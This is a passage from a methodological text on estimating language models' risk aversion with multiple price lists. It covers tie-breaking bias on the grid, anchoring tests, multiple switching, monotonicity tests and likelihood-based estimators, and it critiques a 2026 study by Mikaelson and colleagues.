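Two lists can both run from 5 to 15 tokens but have different middle rows, such as 9 tokens in the first and 11 in the second. A model that responds only to the end rows will switch at the same amount on both lists, while one drawn to the middle row will switch at a higher amount on the second. Adding rows around the expected switching point of a joint list may therefore move that point.

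### How the grid limits the estimate

Showing the model each row separately hides the range, but the spacing of the rows still limits how precisely the switching point can be estimated. On a grid of whole tokens, if the model answers each row the same way every time it sees that row, the estimate can only fall halfway between two consecutive whole numbers.

A risk-neutral model chooses the lottery over 9 certain tokens, and 11 certain tokens over the lottery. At 10 tokens, the lottery's expected value, the model is indifferent, so its choice doesn't reflect its attitude to risk, but it still determines the estimated switching point.

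| Choice at 10 tokens | Recorded certainty equivalent | r |
|---|---|---|
| Always the certain amount | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| Each option half the time | 10.0 | 0 |
| Always the lottery | 10.5 | −0.08 |

In the 2026 token study by Mikaelson and colleagues, five of the nine models had a certainty equivalent of exactly 9.50 when choosing for themselves. The first line of the table shows why this is not evidence of risk aversion. A model that valued the lottery at 9.2 tokens would also be recorded at 9.50. For a model with a clean switch, the result means only that r is between 0 and about 0.13.

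Testing more lotteries does not remove this error if the model breaks every tie the same way. A model that always takes the certain amount at a tie scores half a row below neutrality on every list that includes the expected value as a row, and so does its average. Mikaelson and colleagues allow for this when they classify individual results, by requiring the confidence interval to lie more than half a row from neutrality. They make no such allowance in each model's average risk level.

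They also describe the same kind of result in different ways. In the stability study, they call 9.49 tokens "perfect risk neutrality", but in another experiment, with bare gambles at several stakes, they describe models just below the midpoint as mildly risk averse. That experiment uses the normalized switching position (u), which expresses the certainty equivalent as a fraction of the distance between the lottery's lowest and highest payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash score 0.475 on the widest gambles, which is equivalent to 9.5 tokens out of 20. If the rows were a twentieth of the range apart, tie-breaking alone would produce that score.

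#### Decisive models give less precise estimates

Mixed answers near a model's switching point make the estimate of that point more precise. Claude Opus 5's estimate of 9.10 tokens has an interval from 8.96 to 9.20, a quarter as wide as GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model always chooses the lottery at 9 tokens and the certain amount at 10, any switching point between the two fits the data equally well, and more answers in the same rows do not help. When the answers are mixed, their proportions show which row is closer to the switching point, if the fitted curve has the right shape.

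#### Equal steps in tokens are unequal steps in r

A one-token gap also covers a different range of r in different parts of the list.

| Switch between | Recorded certainty equivalent | Interval of r |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 tokens | 5.5 | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| 7 and 8 tokens | 7.5 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| 9 and 10 tokens | 9.5 | 0 to 0.13 |
| 10 and 11 tokens | 10.5 | −0.16 to 0 |
| 12 and 13 tokens | 12.5 | −0.61 to −0.36 |
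| 14 and 15 tokens | 14.5 | −1.41 to −0.94 |

The last gap is almost six times as wide as the first, so a list centred on the expected value in tokens is lopsided in r.

Resolution also depends on the spread of the lottery. The dollar gambles used by Mikaelson and colleagues pay either half or one and a half times their expected value, so there is less risk to avoid than in the token lottery, and a given r changes the certainty equivalent by less. Their 41 certain amounts are spaced at 2.5% of the expected value, compared with 10% on the token list, but a risk-neutral model that takes the certain amount at a tie would still be recorded with an r of about 0.09, slightly further from zero than the 0.07 on the token list.

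#### When the switching point lies outside the range

A model that takes the certain amount in every row has no switching point on the list. In the study of bare gambles, Qwen3-8B did this on the widest gambles, and its u was recorded as zero. The lowest row of the list determines that value. The experimenter can extend the list or, if the answers pass a dominance row, report the value as an upper limit on the certainty equivalent.

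### What the studies of language models leave open

Mikaelson and colleagues never vary the range of certain amounts for a fixed lottery, so their study does not show whether models anchor on the rows. Their "anchor study" measures choices between bare gambles and certain amounts, at several stakes and spreads, to provide a baseline for the realistic scenarios, not to test for anchoring.

The difference of 1.459 tokens between Claude Opus 5's joint and separate results is only weak evidence of a pull towards the middle of the joint list, because the middle was also the expected value. Such a pull may not fully explain the difference either. If Claude Opus 5's separate answers in that test were close to the 9.10 tokens it gave elsewhere, moving them all the way to the middle, at 10, would have changed them by only 0.9 tokens.

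*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* also provides some indirect evidence. It used two types of question, only one of which listed prices, and the resulting valuations disagreed. Anchoring on the listed prices could explain the disagreement, but so could the different kinds of judgment the questions asked for.

### One lottery with three ranges

A direct test keeps the coin flip for 20 tokens and changes only the certain amounts:

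- low range: 2 to 12 tokens, with 7 in the middle;
- centred range: 5 to 15 tokens, with 10 in the middle;
- high range: 8 to 18 tokens, with 13 in the middle.

Each list has eleven rows one token apart, and all three include the rows from 8 to 12 tokens. The rest of the prompt should be the same for all three lists. It should leave out the lottery's expected value, which Mikaelson and colleagues printed in their dollar prompt, because a model given that value may rely less on the range.

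#### The joint lists

Running 50 passes with rising amounts and 50 with falling amounts for each range takes 300 calls in all. Half of the passes in each direction should show the lottery first. If switching points vary by about one token from pass to pass, the difference between the low and high ranges has a standard error of about 0.14 tokens.

The table shows the average switching points that four kinds of chooser would produce.

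| Chooser | Low range | Centred range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares expected values and takes the certain amount at a tie | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Values the lottery at 8.7 tokens and ignores the range | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Takes the certain amount from the middle row upwards | 6.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Values the lottery at 9 tokens, with λ = 0.25 | 8.5 | 9.25 | 10.0 |

Only the low and high ranges distinguish the first chooser from the third. The third chooser's r would be 0.38 on the low range and −0.47 on the high range, so an analyst could classify it as risk averse using the low range and risk seeking using the high range.

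The fourth chooser's switching points can be used to correct for a partial pull. Its switching point rises by 1.5 tokens when the middle rises by 6, so λ is 1.5/6 = 0.25. Its certainty equivalent without the pull is then (8.5 − 0.25 × 7)/0.75 = 9 tokens. If the pull is constant, the switching point in the centred list should be 9.25. If the observed switching point is clearly different, the pull varies with the range, as it seemed to in the Holt-Laury experiment, and the correction is unreliable.

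A small pull toward the middle of the list can go undetected in a decisive model, because the observed switching point changes only when the model's indifference point crosses a row. With middles six tokens apart and rows one token apart, a λ below about 0.17 may not change the observed switching point. Half-token steps in all three lists would make the test more sensitive without moving the lists' middles.

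#### The separate rows

The separate version needs only one run, because the prompt for 9 tokens, for example, is the same whichever list the row belongs to. The experimenter can collect answers for every amount from 2 to 18 once, then analyse the rows in each range as if they were their own list. With 50 answers per row in each option order, this takes 1,700 calls instead of 3,300.

All three analyses use the same answers in the rows they share, so any difference between their estimates comes from the statistical method. The estimates can differ because a fitted curve has the wrong shape, or because random errors pull a simple count of choices of the certain option towards half the rows. The separate results therefore show how much of the switching point's movement in the joint lists could have come from the analysis alone.

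#### A finer grid near the first crossing

If a model's separate answers switch between 9 and 10 tokens, extra rows at 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 9.9 can show whether it is risk neutral. A model that takes the lottery in all nine extra rows and the certain amount at 10 has a recorded switching point of 9.95, which gives an r of 0.01. A model that refuses 9.2 tokens but accepts 9.3 has a recorded switching point of 9.25 and an r of about 0.10, which is small but no longer explained by the tie at 10 tokens.

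If fractions of a token seem unnatural, dollars and cents allow the same steps. Multiplying every payoff by ten would also allow whole-number steps, but it would change the stakes as well as the grid.

A simpler fix is to avoid the tie by using 8.5, 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5 tokens instead of whole numbers. A risk-neutral model then switches between 9.5 and 10.5, and its switching point is recorded as 10.0. The list of certain amounts that Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre used also avoids the tie, placing €9.45 and €10.55 on either side of an expected value of €10. This spacing removes the bias from tie-breaking, although the estimate can still be off by half a token in either direction.

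#### Which result would show anchoring

Scale anchoring is present if the joint switching point rises from the low to the centred to the high range, and the rise is larger than chance and the analysis of the separate rows can explain. The rows that the lists share should show the same pattern. At 9 tokens, for example, the model should take the certain amount more often on the low list, where 9 is one of the larger offers, than on the high list, where it is one of the smallest.

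If the switching point falls as the range rises, the result contradicts a pull towards the middle and fits the theory that better prospects make choosers more cautious. If the switching point is the same on all three lists, any effect is too small for the grid to detect. A study that finds anchoring should report the separate estimate as its main result, with the three joint switching points and λ beside it.

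## Telling inconsistent switching from random sampling

Ten rows with two options each allow 1,024 patterns of answers. Only 11 of them never switch from the risky option back to the safe one, one for each number of safe choices from zero to ten. No value of r can produce a switch back. A chooser who tossed a coin in each row would give one of these 11 patterns about once in 93 passes.

When a person switches back to the safe option, researchers usually suspect confusion or carelessness. A language model can switch back because it samples each answer at random, even if its probability of choosing the safe option falls steadily down the list. Researchers need to sample the model's answers repeatedly to tell these causes apart, because a single pass through the list is not enough.

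### How often people switch back, and why

In Holt and Laury's first small-stakes task, 28 of the 212 subjects (13%) returned to the safe option at least once. When the same people repeated the list at the end of the session, 14 did (7%). Holt and Laury report a rate of about 5.5% for the largest real payoffs, which amounts to two of only 37 subjects. With hypothetical payoffs, the rate was 8 to 10%. It was 33% with Brown and Healy's separate screens, described earlier.

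One explanation for multiple switching is error. Yu, Zhang and Zuo (2021), in *Multiple switching and data quality in the multiple price list*, found evidence that people misunderstand the task, and a nudge they designed reduced multiple switching. They also found low-quality decisions among people who switched only once and among people of relatively high cognitive ability, so a single switch does not guarantee reliable answers. Bruner (2008) attributes multiple switching to the instructions. Instructions that stressed why the payment rule rewards honest answers reduced it from 13.3% to 2.3% in one format and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another.

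Indifference can also cause inconsistent switching. Someone who values the two options in rows 5 and 6 about equally may tick either one in each row, and a quarter of such people would tick risky and then safe by chance. This can explain a switch back to safe near the switching point, but not one in row 9.

People may also mix on purpose. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had subjects make the same choice twenty times. Some subjects varied their answers, and others always picked the same option. One possible reason for varying is the mistaken belief that a win in one repetition makes a win in the next less likely. To rule this out, the researchers ran a version in which a single draw settled all twenty repetitions, and people mixed just as much.

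*Multiple-switching behavior in choice-list elicitation of risk preference* (Chew, Miao and colleagues, 2022) also treats switching back as a form of random choice, and separates regular from irregular patterns. Subjects with more irregular switching were more likely to violate first-order stochastic dominance, meaning they chose an option that is worse whatever one's attitude to risk. The positions of the extra switches are therefore informative, and recording only whether a subject switched back discards them.

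### An orderly curve that produces disorderly passes

Suppose a model sees each Holt-Laury row in a fresh context and chooses the safe option with these probabilities.

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choices | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The curve falls at every row and crosses 50% once, at row 5. Now take one answer from each row and read the ten as a pass. The probability of a clean switch after row 5 is the probability of five safe answers followed by five risky ones:

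0.98 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.88 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 17.7%.

A clean switch after row 4 is equally likely, and clean switches after row 3 and row 6 each have a probability of 6.5%. Together, the 11 orderly patterns have a probability of 50.4%. In the other 49.6% of passes, the model switches back from risky to safe at least once, even though its underlying tendencies are orderly.

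The share of passes with multiple switching also depends on the temperature. Under the formula from Buchanan and Foster given earlier, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds in every row. The curve becomes steeper but still crosses 50% at row 5, and the share drops to about 16%. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a model that looked very inconsistent look like an ordinary human subject.

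When the rows are presented separately, the analyst decides which answers to group into a pass. The first answer to row 1 is no more closely connected to the first answer to row 2 than to the fiftieth. The multiple-switching rate can therefore be calculated from the curve, as above, and adds no information to it.

A joint list is different because the model can make its answers consistent across rows. Suppose it switches exactly once in every pass, after row 4 in 23% of passes, after row 5 in another 23%, after row 3 in 15%, and so on. The pooled answers then give exactly the curve in the table, even though no pass has more than one switch.

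| How the answers arise | Where the curve crosses 50% | Passes with multiple switching |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rows, temperature 1 | Row 5 | 50% |
| Separate rows, temperature 0.5 | Row 5 | 16% |
| Joint list, one switch per pass at varying rows | Row 5 | 0% |

On a joint list, the analyst can compare the observed rate of inconsistent switching with the rate expected from independent draws from the same curve. If the observed rate is much lower, the model is keeping its answers consistent with one another.

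#### Rates for particular models

Mikaelson and colleagues report how gradual the choice curves are, but do not publish a per-pass rate of multiple switching for any model. They call a curve gradual when, within a given option order, the share of choices of the certain option takes at least one full row to rise from 25% to 75%. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had gradual curves in several conditions. Such curves were rare or absent in the other models.

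At this threshold, the curve takes exactly one row to climb from 25% to 75%. If it is logistic, about 12% of passes assembled from independent answers will contain multiple switching, close to the 13% in Holt and Laury's first task. Most frontier models should therefore fall below the human rate in most conditions, and the three with gradual curves should exceed it in several. The comparison is loose because Holt and Laury's subjects saw the whole list on paper.

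### A monotonicity test on the choice curve

A consistent model's choice curve should be monotone. The probability of choosing the safe option should never rise from one row to the next on the Holt-Laury list, and should never fall on a list with a fixed lottery and rising certain amounts. The test below uses the Holt-Laury direction and checks whether the sampled shares depart from a monotone curve by more than chance would explain.

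1. Calculate the share of safe choices in each row, pᵢ, from nᵢ valid answers. These are the free proportions, which may go up and down.

2. Find the closest curve that never rises, called the isotonic fit. Go down the list, and wherever a row has a higher share than the row before it, replace both with their average, weighted by the number of answers. If the new average exceeds the row above, include that row in the average too. Call the fitted shares mᵢ.

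3. Measure the distance between the two:

T = 2 × Σ nᵢ [ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − mᵢ)) ].

A term whose share is zero counts as zero. T is zero if the free proportions never rise, and grows with the size of any rise.

4. Run a bootstrap. Treat the isotonic fit as the truth, simulate nᵢ answers in every row from it, fit the simulated data in the same way and record the new T. Repeat this a few thousand times.

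5. The p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as the observed value. A small one means that a monotone curve would rarely produce such a large rise.

Suppose a model always chooses the safe option in rows 1 to 3 and the risky one from row 6 on. It chooses the safe option in 31 of 50 calls in row 4 and 35 of 50 in row 5. Because the share rises from 62% to 70%, the isotonic fit sets both rows to 66%. T is 0.71, and about one in five simulations from a monotone curve gives a value at least that large, so the rise is no evidence against monotonicity. If the counts were 24 and 38 instead, the share would rise from 48% to 76% and T would be 8.5, a value reached in only about two simulations in a thousand.

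With 50 answers per row and a near-even split, the test rejects at the 5% level only if the rise between two neighbouring rows is at least about 16 percentage points. With 200 answers per row, the threshold falls to about 8 points. Passing the test therefore means that the experiment found no large reversal, and the report should state the number of answers per row.

The test is best run separately for each option order. Combining the orders can hide a reversal that appears in one of them, and it can create a reversal that appears in neither if the orders have unequal numbers of valid answers.

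#### Why a fitted S-curve is no substitute

Logistic regression assumes a curve with a single crossing, so it returns a certainty equivalent even when the data don't have one. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimation imposes this shape, and they screen the curves for reversals before fitting. The certain option should be chosen more often as its amount rises, so they count a reversal when its share falls from one row to the next by more than both five percentage points and 2.25 standard errors of the difference.

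With 50 answers in each row, this rule allows a fall of about 22 points when the model's answers are evenly split. If the earlier row is unanimous, six answers the other way in the next row are enough to trigger it. This simple rule can miss a slow drift in the wrong direction. Shares of 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% in four successive rows would pass, because each step is only 10 points. The isotonic test pools all four rows at 55% and gives a T of about 10, with a p-value of roughly 0.01.

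### Patterns that repeat at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer with the higher score, so there is no random sampling. A model with the orderly curve shown earlier would then choose the safe option in rows 1 to 4 and the risky option from row 6 on. In row 5, where the scores are equal, it could choose either option.

Now suppose that on every repetition the model chooses the safe option in rows 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 and the risky option in the rest. The risky choice in row 3 implies an r below −0.49, and the safe choice in row 7 implies an r above 0.68. Random sampling cannot explain this contradiction, because the model's more likely answer switches between safe and risky more than once down the list.

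The inconsistency may still have a superficial cause, such as position bias that varies from row to row or the way the model handles particular numbers, such as 30% and 70%. Rerunning the list with the options swapped, then with every payoff multiplied by seven, and then with the probabilities written as "3 in 10" helps locate the cause. If row 3 becomes a safe choice under one of these changes, the anomaly comes from the wording or layout. If rows 3 and 7 remain inconsistent with the other rows in every version, the choices do not fit the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) model, and the study should not report a coefficient.

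A temperature-zero run shows only which option the model is more likely to choose in each row. It can exaggerate a trivial reversal, since a model that chooses an option with probability 51%, 49% and 51% in three consecutive rows appears to switch fully and then switch back. It can also miss a substantial reversal, because a probability that falls from 95% to 60% and returns to 90% never drops below 50%. The sampled curve shows how large the reversal is, so the experimenter needs both. For models that reason before they answer, a temperature-zero run produces only one line of reasoning, and some providers don't let users change the temperature.

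#### When a model changes its method between rows

Mikaelson and colleagues found one task on which several models failed the monotonicity check despite being consistent elsewhere. It asked a pension fund manager to choose between a fund with a certain annual return and one that would return either 12% or 2% a year for a decade. In their written reasoning, models sometimes went beyond the average return of 7% and calculated the fund's expected value after ten years of compounding, a geometric mean or an expected logarithmic utility. The researchers counted 82 such replies in the study, 74 of them in this task.

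If a model uses several methods and each gives a rising curve, the combined curve can reverse only if the mix of methods changes between rows. With the same mix in every row, the combined curve would be an average of rising curves, so it would rise too. The mix might change if, for example, a guaranteed return of 7%, equal to the simple average, led the model to calculate compound returns more often. The study does not report the mix by row, so this explanation is a conjecture.

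### What counting safe choices hides

Holt and Laury's count of safe choices is a reasonable summary for a group of people who make few errors. Dropping the people who switched back typically changed the average count by less than 0.2 choices.

Counting safe choices discards the order of the answers. A model that chose the safe option in rows 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 made five safe choices, so the conversion table puts its r between 0.15 and 0.41, the same interval as for a clean switch after row 5. There are 252 ways to make five safe choices in ten rows, and only one is a clean switch from safe to risky.

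#### Trembles push the count towards the middle

A tremble is a fixed probability, w, that a choice is made at random whatever the options are worth. Take a risk-neutral chooser on the Holt-Laury list. Without trembles, it makes four safe choices. With them, it answers deliberately with probability 1 − w in each row and tosses a coin otherwise, and ten coin tosses give five safe choices on average. The expected count is

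4(1 − w) + 5w = 4 + w.

At w = 0.2, the average number of safe choices is 4.2, close to the risk-neutral count of 4. However, 34% of passes contain five or more safe choices and only 20% contain three or fewer, so an analyst who classified each pass separately would find more risk aversion than risk seeking in a risk-neutral chooser.

If someone whose true count is k safe choices picks at random with probability w on each row, their average count becomes k + w(5 − k). Trembles therefore pull the average toward five. Someone with a true count of seven averages 6.6 at w = 0.2 and looks less cautious than they are. Holt and Laury's subjects averaged 5.2, close to five, where this bias is zero, which may be why dropping the inconsistent switchers changed so little.

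Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability: Preferences or Noise?*, showed that this bias can create a false finding. Earlier studies had reported that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk averse. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of the Danish population several choice tasks, designed so that random answers would inflate measured risk aversion in some and deflate it in others. Measured risk aversion correlated negatively with cognitive ability in the first kind of task and positively in the second. They concluded that cognitive ability is related to random decision making rather than to risk preferences.

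The same error could affect comparisons of language models. If a small model trembles more than a large one and both are risk neutral, the small model will make more safe choices on the Holt-Laury list and appear more cautious. But on the token list of Mikaelson and colleagues, random answers pull the count towards risk neutrality, so trembles alone cannot explain their finding that older models were more risk averse. GPT-4.1, for example, had a certainty equivalent of 7.57 tokens, against 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

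The choice curve can distinguish trembles from hesitation near the switching point. A tremble adds the same error to every row, including the dominance row, where the model gives the wrong answer with probability w/2. At w = 0.2, it gives about 5 wrong answers in 50. In the orderly curve shown earlier, the model fails the dominance row only 1% of the time, so w is at most 0.02, and nearly all of the model's randomness comes from rows where the two options are close in value.

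### Four remedies and what they assume

Researchers who work with human subjects handle multiple switching in four main ways. The last column shows the result of each for the risk-neutral chooser with w = 0.2, whose true count is four.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drop passes that switch back | The remaining passes represent the same preference and are free of error | 4.0 safe choices, from 44% of the passes |
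| Allow only one switch | The chooser has a single switching point and reports it correctly | One switching point, with the errors out of sight |
| Count safe choices | Errors in the two directions cancel | 4.2 safe choices |
| Model the error | Errors follow the chosen formula | 4.0 safe choices and w = 0.2, if the formula is right |

Dropping disorderly passes gives the correct average here because, around a true count of four, errors that leave a pass orderly are equally likely to raise or lower the count. But it wastes data, and with human subjects it can bias the sample if people who switch back differ from the rest. If a model's curve is not monotone, dropping passes is misleading because it keeps only the few that happened to look orderly. An analyst could discard nine passes in ten and publish a precise coefficient from the remainder.

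A format that allows only one switch prevents the problem from appearing in the data, as it did in Goeree and García-Pola's experiment.

Jack, McDermott and Sautmann, in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, recommend the fourth remedy. They treat both repeated switching and never switching as signs of high error rates. They combine a randomised design with a statistical model in which each choice depends on an underlying value plus an error. In a choice experiment in South Africa, they found order effects that would have distorted the conclusions without correction. Such a model can use every answer, but it returns an estimate even when its assumptions are false. For example, a model that assumes a monotone curve and random error will treat a systematic reversal as noise.

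With a language model, the experimenter can check whether reversals are random by drawing more samples, which shrinks random error but leaves a systematic reversal in place. The sensible order is to keep every valid answer, test the choice curve, and fit an error model only if the curve passes. If it fails, the experimenter can collect more answers in the rows where it failed. If a reversal persists, the study should report it as a result and publish the curve without a coefficient.

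### Which conditions the 2026 study excluded

Mikaelson and colleagues summarised each model from 21 conditions, eight with tokens and thirteen with realistic scenarios. They excluded a condition if the choice curve had a reversal, the certainty equivalent fell at an end of the list, or the model chose an obviously worse option at either end.

Of these reasons, a reversal suggests an inconsistent preference, but a certainty equivalent at the end of the list may reflect a strong, consistent attitude. The third suggests that the model misread the task, but only if the list extends as far as the lottery's payoffs, and the token list does not.

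#### Qwen3-8B

The study describes Qwen3-8B's average risk attitude as indistinguishable from risk neutrality, but that average covers only six of the model's 21 conditions because the other 15 were excluded.

When the model chose for itself with plain tokens, it switched cleanly between 9 and 10. Three token conditions with added consequences produced non-monotone curves: steering for the model itself, steering for another AI, and GPU cores for another AI. Steering for another AI also produced the largest shift in the token experiment, 4.13 tokens toward caution.

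Without the check, that condition would have had a fitted certainty equivalent of about 5.45 tokens and an r of about 0.47, or "risk averse" in Holt and Laury's classification. A reader could not have told from the coefficient that the underlying curve contained a reversal. Excluding the condition was right, but the three fitted shifts were all toward caution, so the neutral average may partly reflect which conditions passed the check.

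#### From 16 exclusions to 6

The study also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, leaving out Qwen3-8B. Each generation had 147 conditions in all.

| Generation | Usable | Excluded | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 131 | 16 | 11% |
| Newer models | 141 | 6 | 4% |

Mikaelson and colleagues cite the fall from 16 to 6 as a sign that newer models are more consistent. They point out that every call was independent, so the models could not have produced orderly curves by using earlier answers.

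The study doesn't break down the exclusion totals by the three reasons for exclusion, so some of the fall could come from the change in risk attitude instead. The older models were more risk averse, and GPT-4o, the most extreme, had an average normalized switching position (u) of only 0.17, where 0.5 is neutral and zero is the lowest point on the list. A model that switches so close to the end is more likely to have no switch point within the list in some conditions, and the study excludes those conditions even if every answer was orderly. This rarely happens with newer models because they switch near the middle.

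Counting reversals alone would show how much of the improvement is greater consistency. Such a study should list the excluded conditions by model and reason, publish their choice curves, and apply the same thresholds to every model. It should also report the average attitude again with the consistent but extreme conditions restored at the end of the list.

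## Estimating a risk-aversion coefficient from a model's choices

Once a choice curve has passed the monotonicity test, an analyst can convert it into a coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (r). Estimators differ in how much they assume about the model's errors and utility function, but they all start from the same data: the number of valid answers in each row (nᵢ) and the number of those that are safe choices (kᵢ), with both option orders equally represented.

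### An interval from the switching row

The simplest way to estimate r is to take the majority answer in each row and look up r in the conversion table. If a model mostly chooses the safe option in rows 1 to 5 of the Holt-Laury list and the risky one in rows 6 to 10, its r lies between 0.15 and 0.41. This method assigns a likelihood of 1 to every r that predicts all ten majority answers and 0 to the rest.

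Estimating r from the majority choice in each row requires no theory of error, but it treats a 26-out-of-50 majority the same as a unanimous one. If the model is evenly split in row 5, chance decides whether the analyst reports an r between −0.15 and 0.15 or between 0.15 and 0.41. If the model is close to evenly split in every row, the majority choice switches back and forth several times down the list, and no r is consistent with all of the majority choices.

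The interval also depends on the CRRA formula. In the experiment by Goeree and García-Pola, the safe option paid $21 or $16 and the risky option $38.50 or $1. Set the utility of $1 to 0 and that of $38.50 to 1. A person who makes six safe choices and then switches reveals only that

1 − (4/6) × u(16) ≤ u(21) ≤ 1 − (3/7) × u(16).

Under CRRA, this puts r between 0.37 and 0.64. But the inequality also holds for someone whose utility is 0.60 at $16 and 0.65 at $21. That utility rises steeply up to $16, barely rises between $16 and $21, and then rises faster again, so no single label such as "risk averse" describes it. Goeree and García-Pola show that utility functions of this kind can produce any number of safe choices.

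### The 50% crossing of a logistic curve

The next estimator uses the size of each majority. Mikaelson and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the share of answers that choose the certain amount c:

log-odds of the certain amount = β₀ + β₁c.

The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the log-odds are zero, c* = −β₀/β₁. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

ln L = Σ [kᵢ ln Pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)],

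where Pᵢ is the curve's predicted share in row i. If a model switches cleanly, the best-fitting slope is infinite, so the researchers add a small penalty on large coefficients to keep the calculation stable.

The analyst uses the utility function only at the end, to convert c* into r with the formula given earlier. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent of 9.10 tokens (interval 8.96 to 9.20) gives an r of 0.12 (interval 0.11 to 0.14). Kimi K3's certainty equivalent when choosing for a human, 7.76 tokens (interval 7.36 to 8.15), gives an r of 0.27 (interval 0.23 to 0.31).

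On the Holt-Laury list, the curve crosses 50% at a probability p* instead of an amount, and r solves

p* / (1 − p*) = [u(1.60) − u(0.10)] / [u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

A crossing halfway between rows 5 and 6, where p* is 55%, gives an r of 0.28.

#### The profile-likelihood interval

To find an interval for c*, Mikaelson and colleagues test one candidate value at a time. They force the curve to pass through 50% at the candidate c, find the slope that then fits best, and record the log-likelihood ℓ(c). The candidate stays in the 95% interval if

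2 × [ℓmax − ℓ(c)] ≤ 3.84,

where ℓmax is the log-likelihood of the unrestricted curve. For a model that switches cleanly between 9 and 10 tokens, this test produces the interval from 9.02 to 9.98 mentioned earlier.

This method also shows when the data contain no usable crossing. Suppose a model gives 50 answers per row, and the share choosing the certain payment rises only from 44% at 5 tokens to 56% at 15. A flat line at 50% then passes the test, and it is compatible with a crossing anywhere. The interval covers the whole list, from r = 0.50 down to −1.41, so the study cannot report a coefficient.

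A conventional standard error can hide this problem. The delta method approximates the uncertainty of a ratio from the uncertainty of its two parts. Here it gives an interval from 6.5 to 13.5 tokens, which looks imprecise but informative. Buchanan and Foster use the delta method for a similar ratio and call it convenient "away from weak-ratio cases", but a near-flat choice curve is a weak-ratio case because the denominator is close to zero.

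If the curve is flat at 70% instead, the crossing lies outside the list's range. A slightly positive slope puts it below 5 tokens and a slightly negative one puts it above 15, so a few answers can change the estimate from extreme caution to extreme risk seeking.

The formula also gives a plausible r when the curve slopes in the wrong direction. If the share of certain choices falls along a logistic curve from 90% at 5 tokens to 10% at 15, the ratio −β₀/β₁ is still 10 tokens, which converts to an r of 0. The analyst therefore has to check the sign of β₁ before converting the ratio.

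### Maximum likelihood with an error term

Structural estimators use the same log-likelihood as before but calculate the predicted shares Pᵢ from a theory of error and a CRRA utility function with coefficient r. Dᵢ(r) is the expected utility of the safe option in row i minus that of the risky option.

With additive noise, the chooser compares the two utilities with a random error added:

Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp[−Dᵢ(r)/μ]).

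Here μ is the noise scale. When it is small, the chooser almost always picks the option with the higher expected utility.

With a tremble, the chooser picks at random with probability w and otherwise makes no mistakes:

Pᵢ = 1 − w/2 if Dᵢ(r) is positive, and w/2 if it is negative.

With a randomly varying r, the chooser applies expected utility without error but draws a new coefficient for each choice. Let the draws follow a logistic distribution with centre r and spread s, and let rᵢ be the cutoff at which the two options in row i are equally good. The chooser takes the safe option whenever the draw exceeds the cutoff:

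Pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r − rᵢ)/s]).

These theories differ in how well they fit the previous section's orderly Holt-Laury curve, which falls from 98% in row 1 to 50% in row 5 and 1% in row 10. Additive noise reproduces the curve almost perfectly with r = 0.15 and μ = 0.32. The tremble model needs a w of about 0.29 and predicts 14% errors in every row, although the curve shows almost none at either end. The random-coefficient model cannot produce a safe choice in row 10, the dominance row, so a single one reduces its likelihood to zero. Analysts therefore usually add a tremble to it.

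Additive noise fits well here because the additive model is equivalent to the logistic curve from the previous subsection. The payoffs are the same in every row of this list, so Dᵢ(r) is linear in the probability of the higher payoff, and the two models differ only in how they express the curve's two parameters. If the analyst estimates μ freely on one Holt-Laury list, the likelihood method returns the same r as the 50% crossing.

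The estimators differ more when the curve is bad. The table shows each one's estimate on the token list, where the share of choices for the certain option should rise with the amount.

| Estimator | Flat at 50% | Flat at 70% | Falls steadily from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching row | No consistent switch | r above 0.5 | No r fits |
| 50% crossing | Any amount on the list | Off the list, at either end | 10 tokens, with a negative slope |
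| Additive noise | μ grows without limit, r undetermined | r approaches 1, μ grows without limit | μ grows without limit, r undetermined |
| Tremble | w = 1, r undetermined | r above 0.5, w = 0.6 | w = 1, r undetermined |
| Random r | s grows without limit, r undetermined | r and s both grow without limit | s grows without limit, r undetermined |

The additive result for a curve flat at 70% is the most misleading. As r approaches 1 from below, the difference in utility between any certain amount and a gamble that may pay nothing becomes very large and nearly the same in every row. A very large μ then converts this difference into a constant choice probability of 70%. The software may therefore report an r of 0.99, which is "highly risk averse" in the Holt-Laury classification, for a model whose choices did not respond to the amounts.

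### How temperature enters the noise

Economists who study people have to guess the distribution of the error. For a language model that answers with one token, the distribution is known. Buchanan and Foster prove that the usual sampling rule, called softmax, is exactly a logit random-utility model. Let z be the score that the network assigns to a token. Drawing a token by softmax at temperature τ gives the same probabilities as adding a random shock to every score,

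z + τε,

and taking the token with the highest total. The shocks ε are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic distribution, which leads to the formula given earlier for the odds of A over B.

Buchanan and Foster link scores to preferences by assuming that an option's score equals κ times its utility, plus a constant shared by all options in the prompt. The noise scale in the additive model is then μ = τ/κ. The experimenter sets the temperature τ, but κ is a property of the model that measures how strongly its scores respond to utility. Only the ratio τ/κ can be estimated from sampled choices, so studies that compare noise across models need to use the same temperature throughout.

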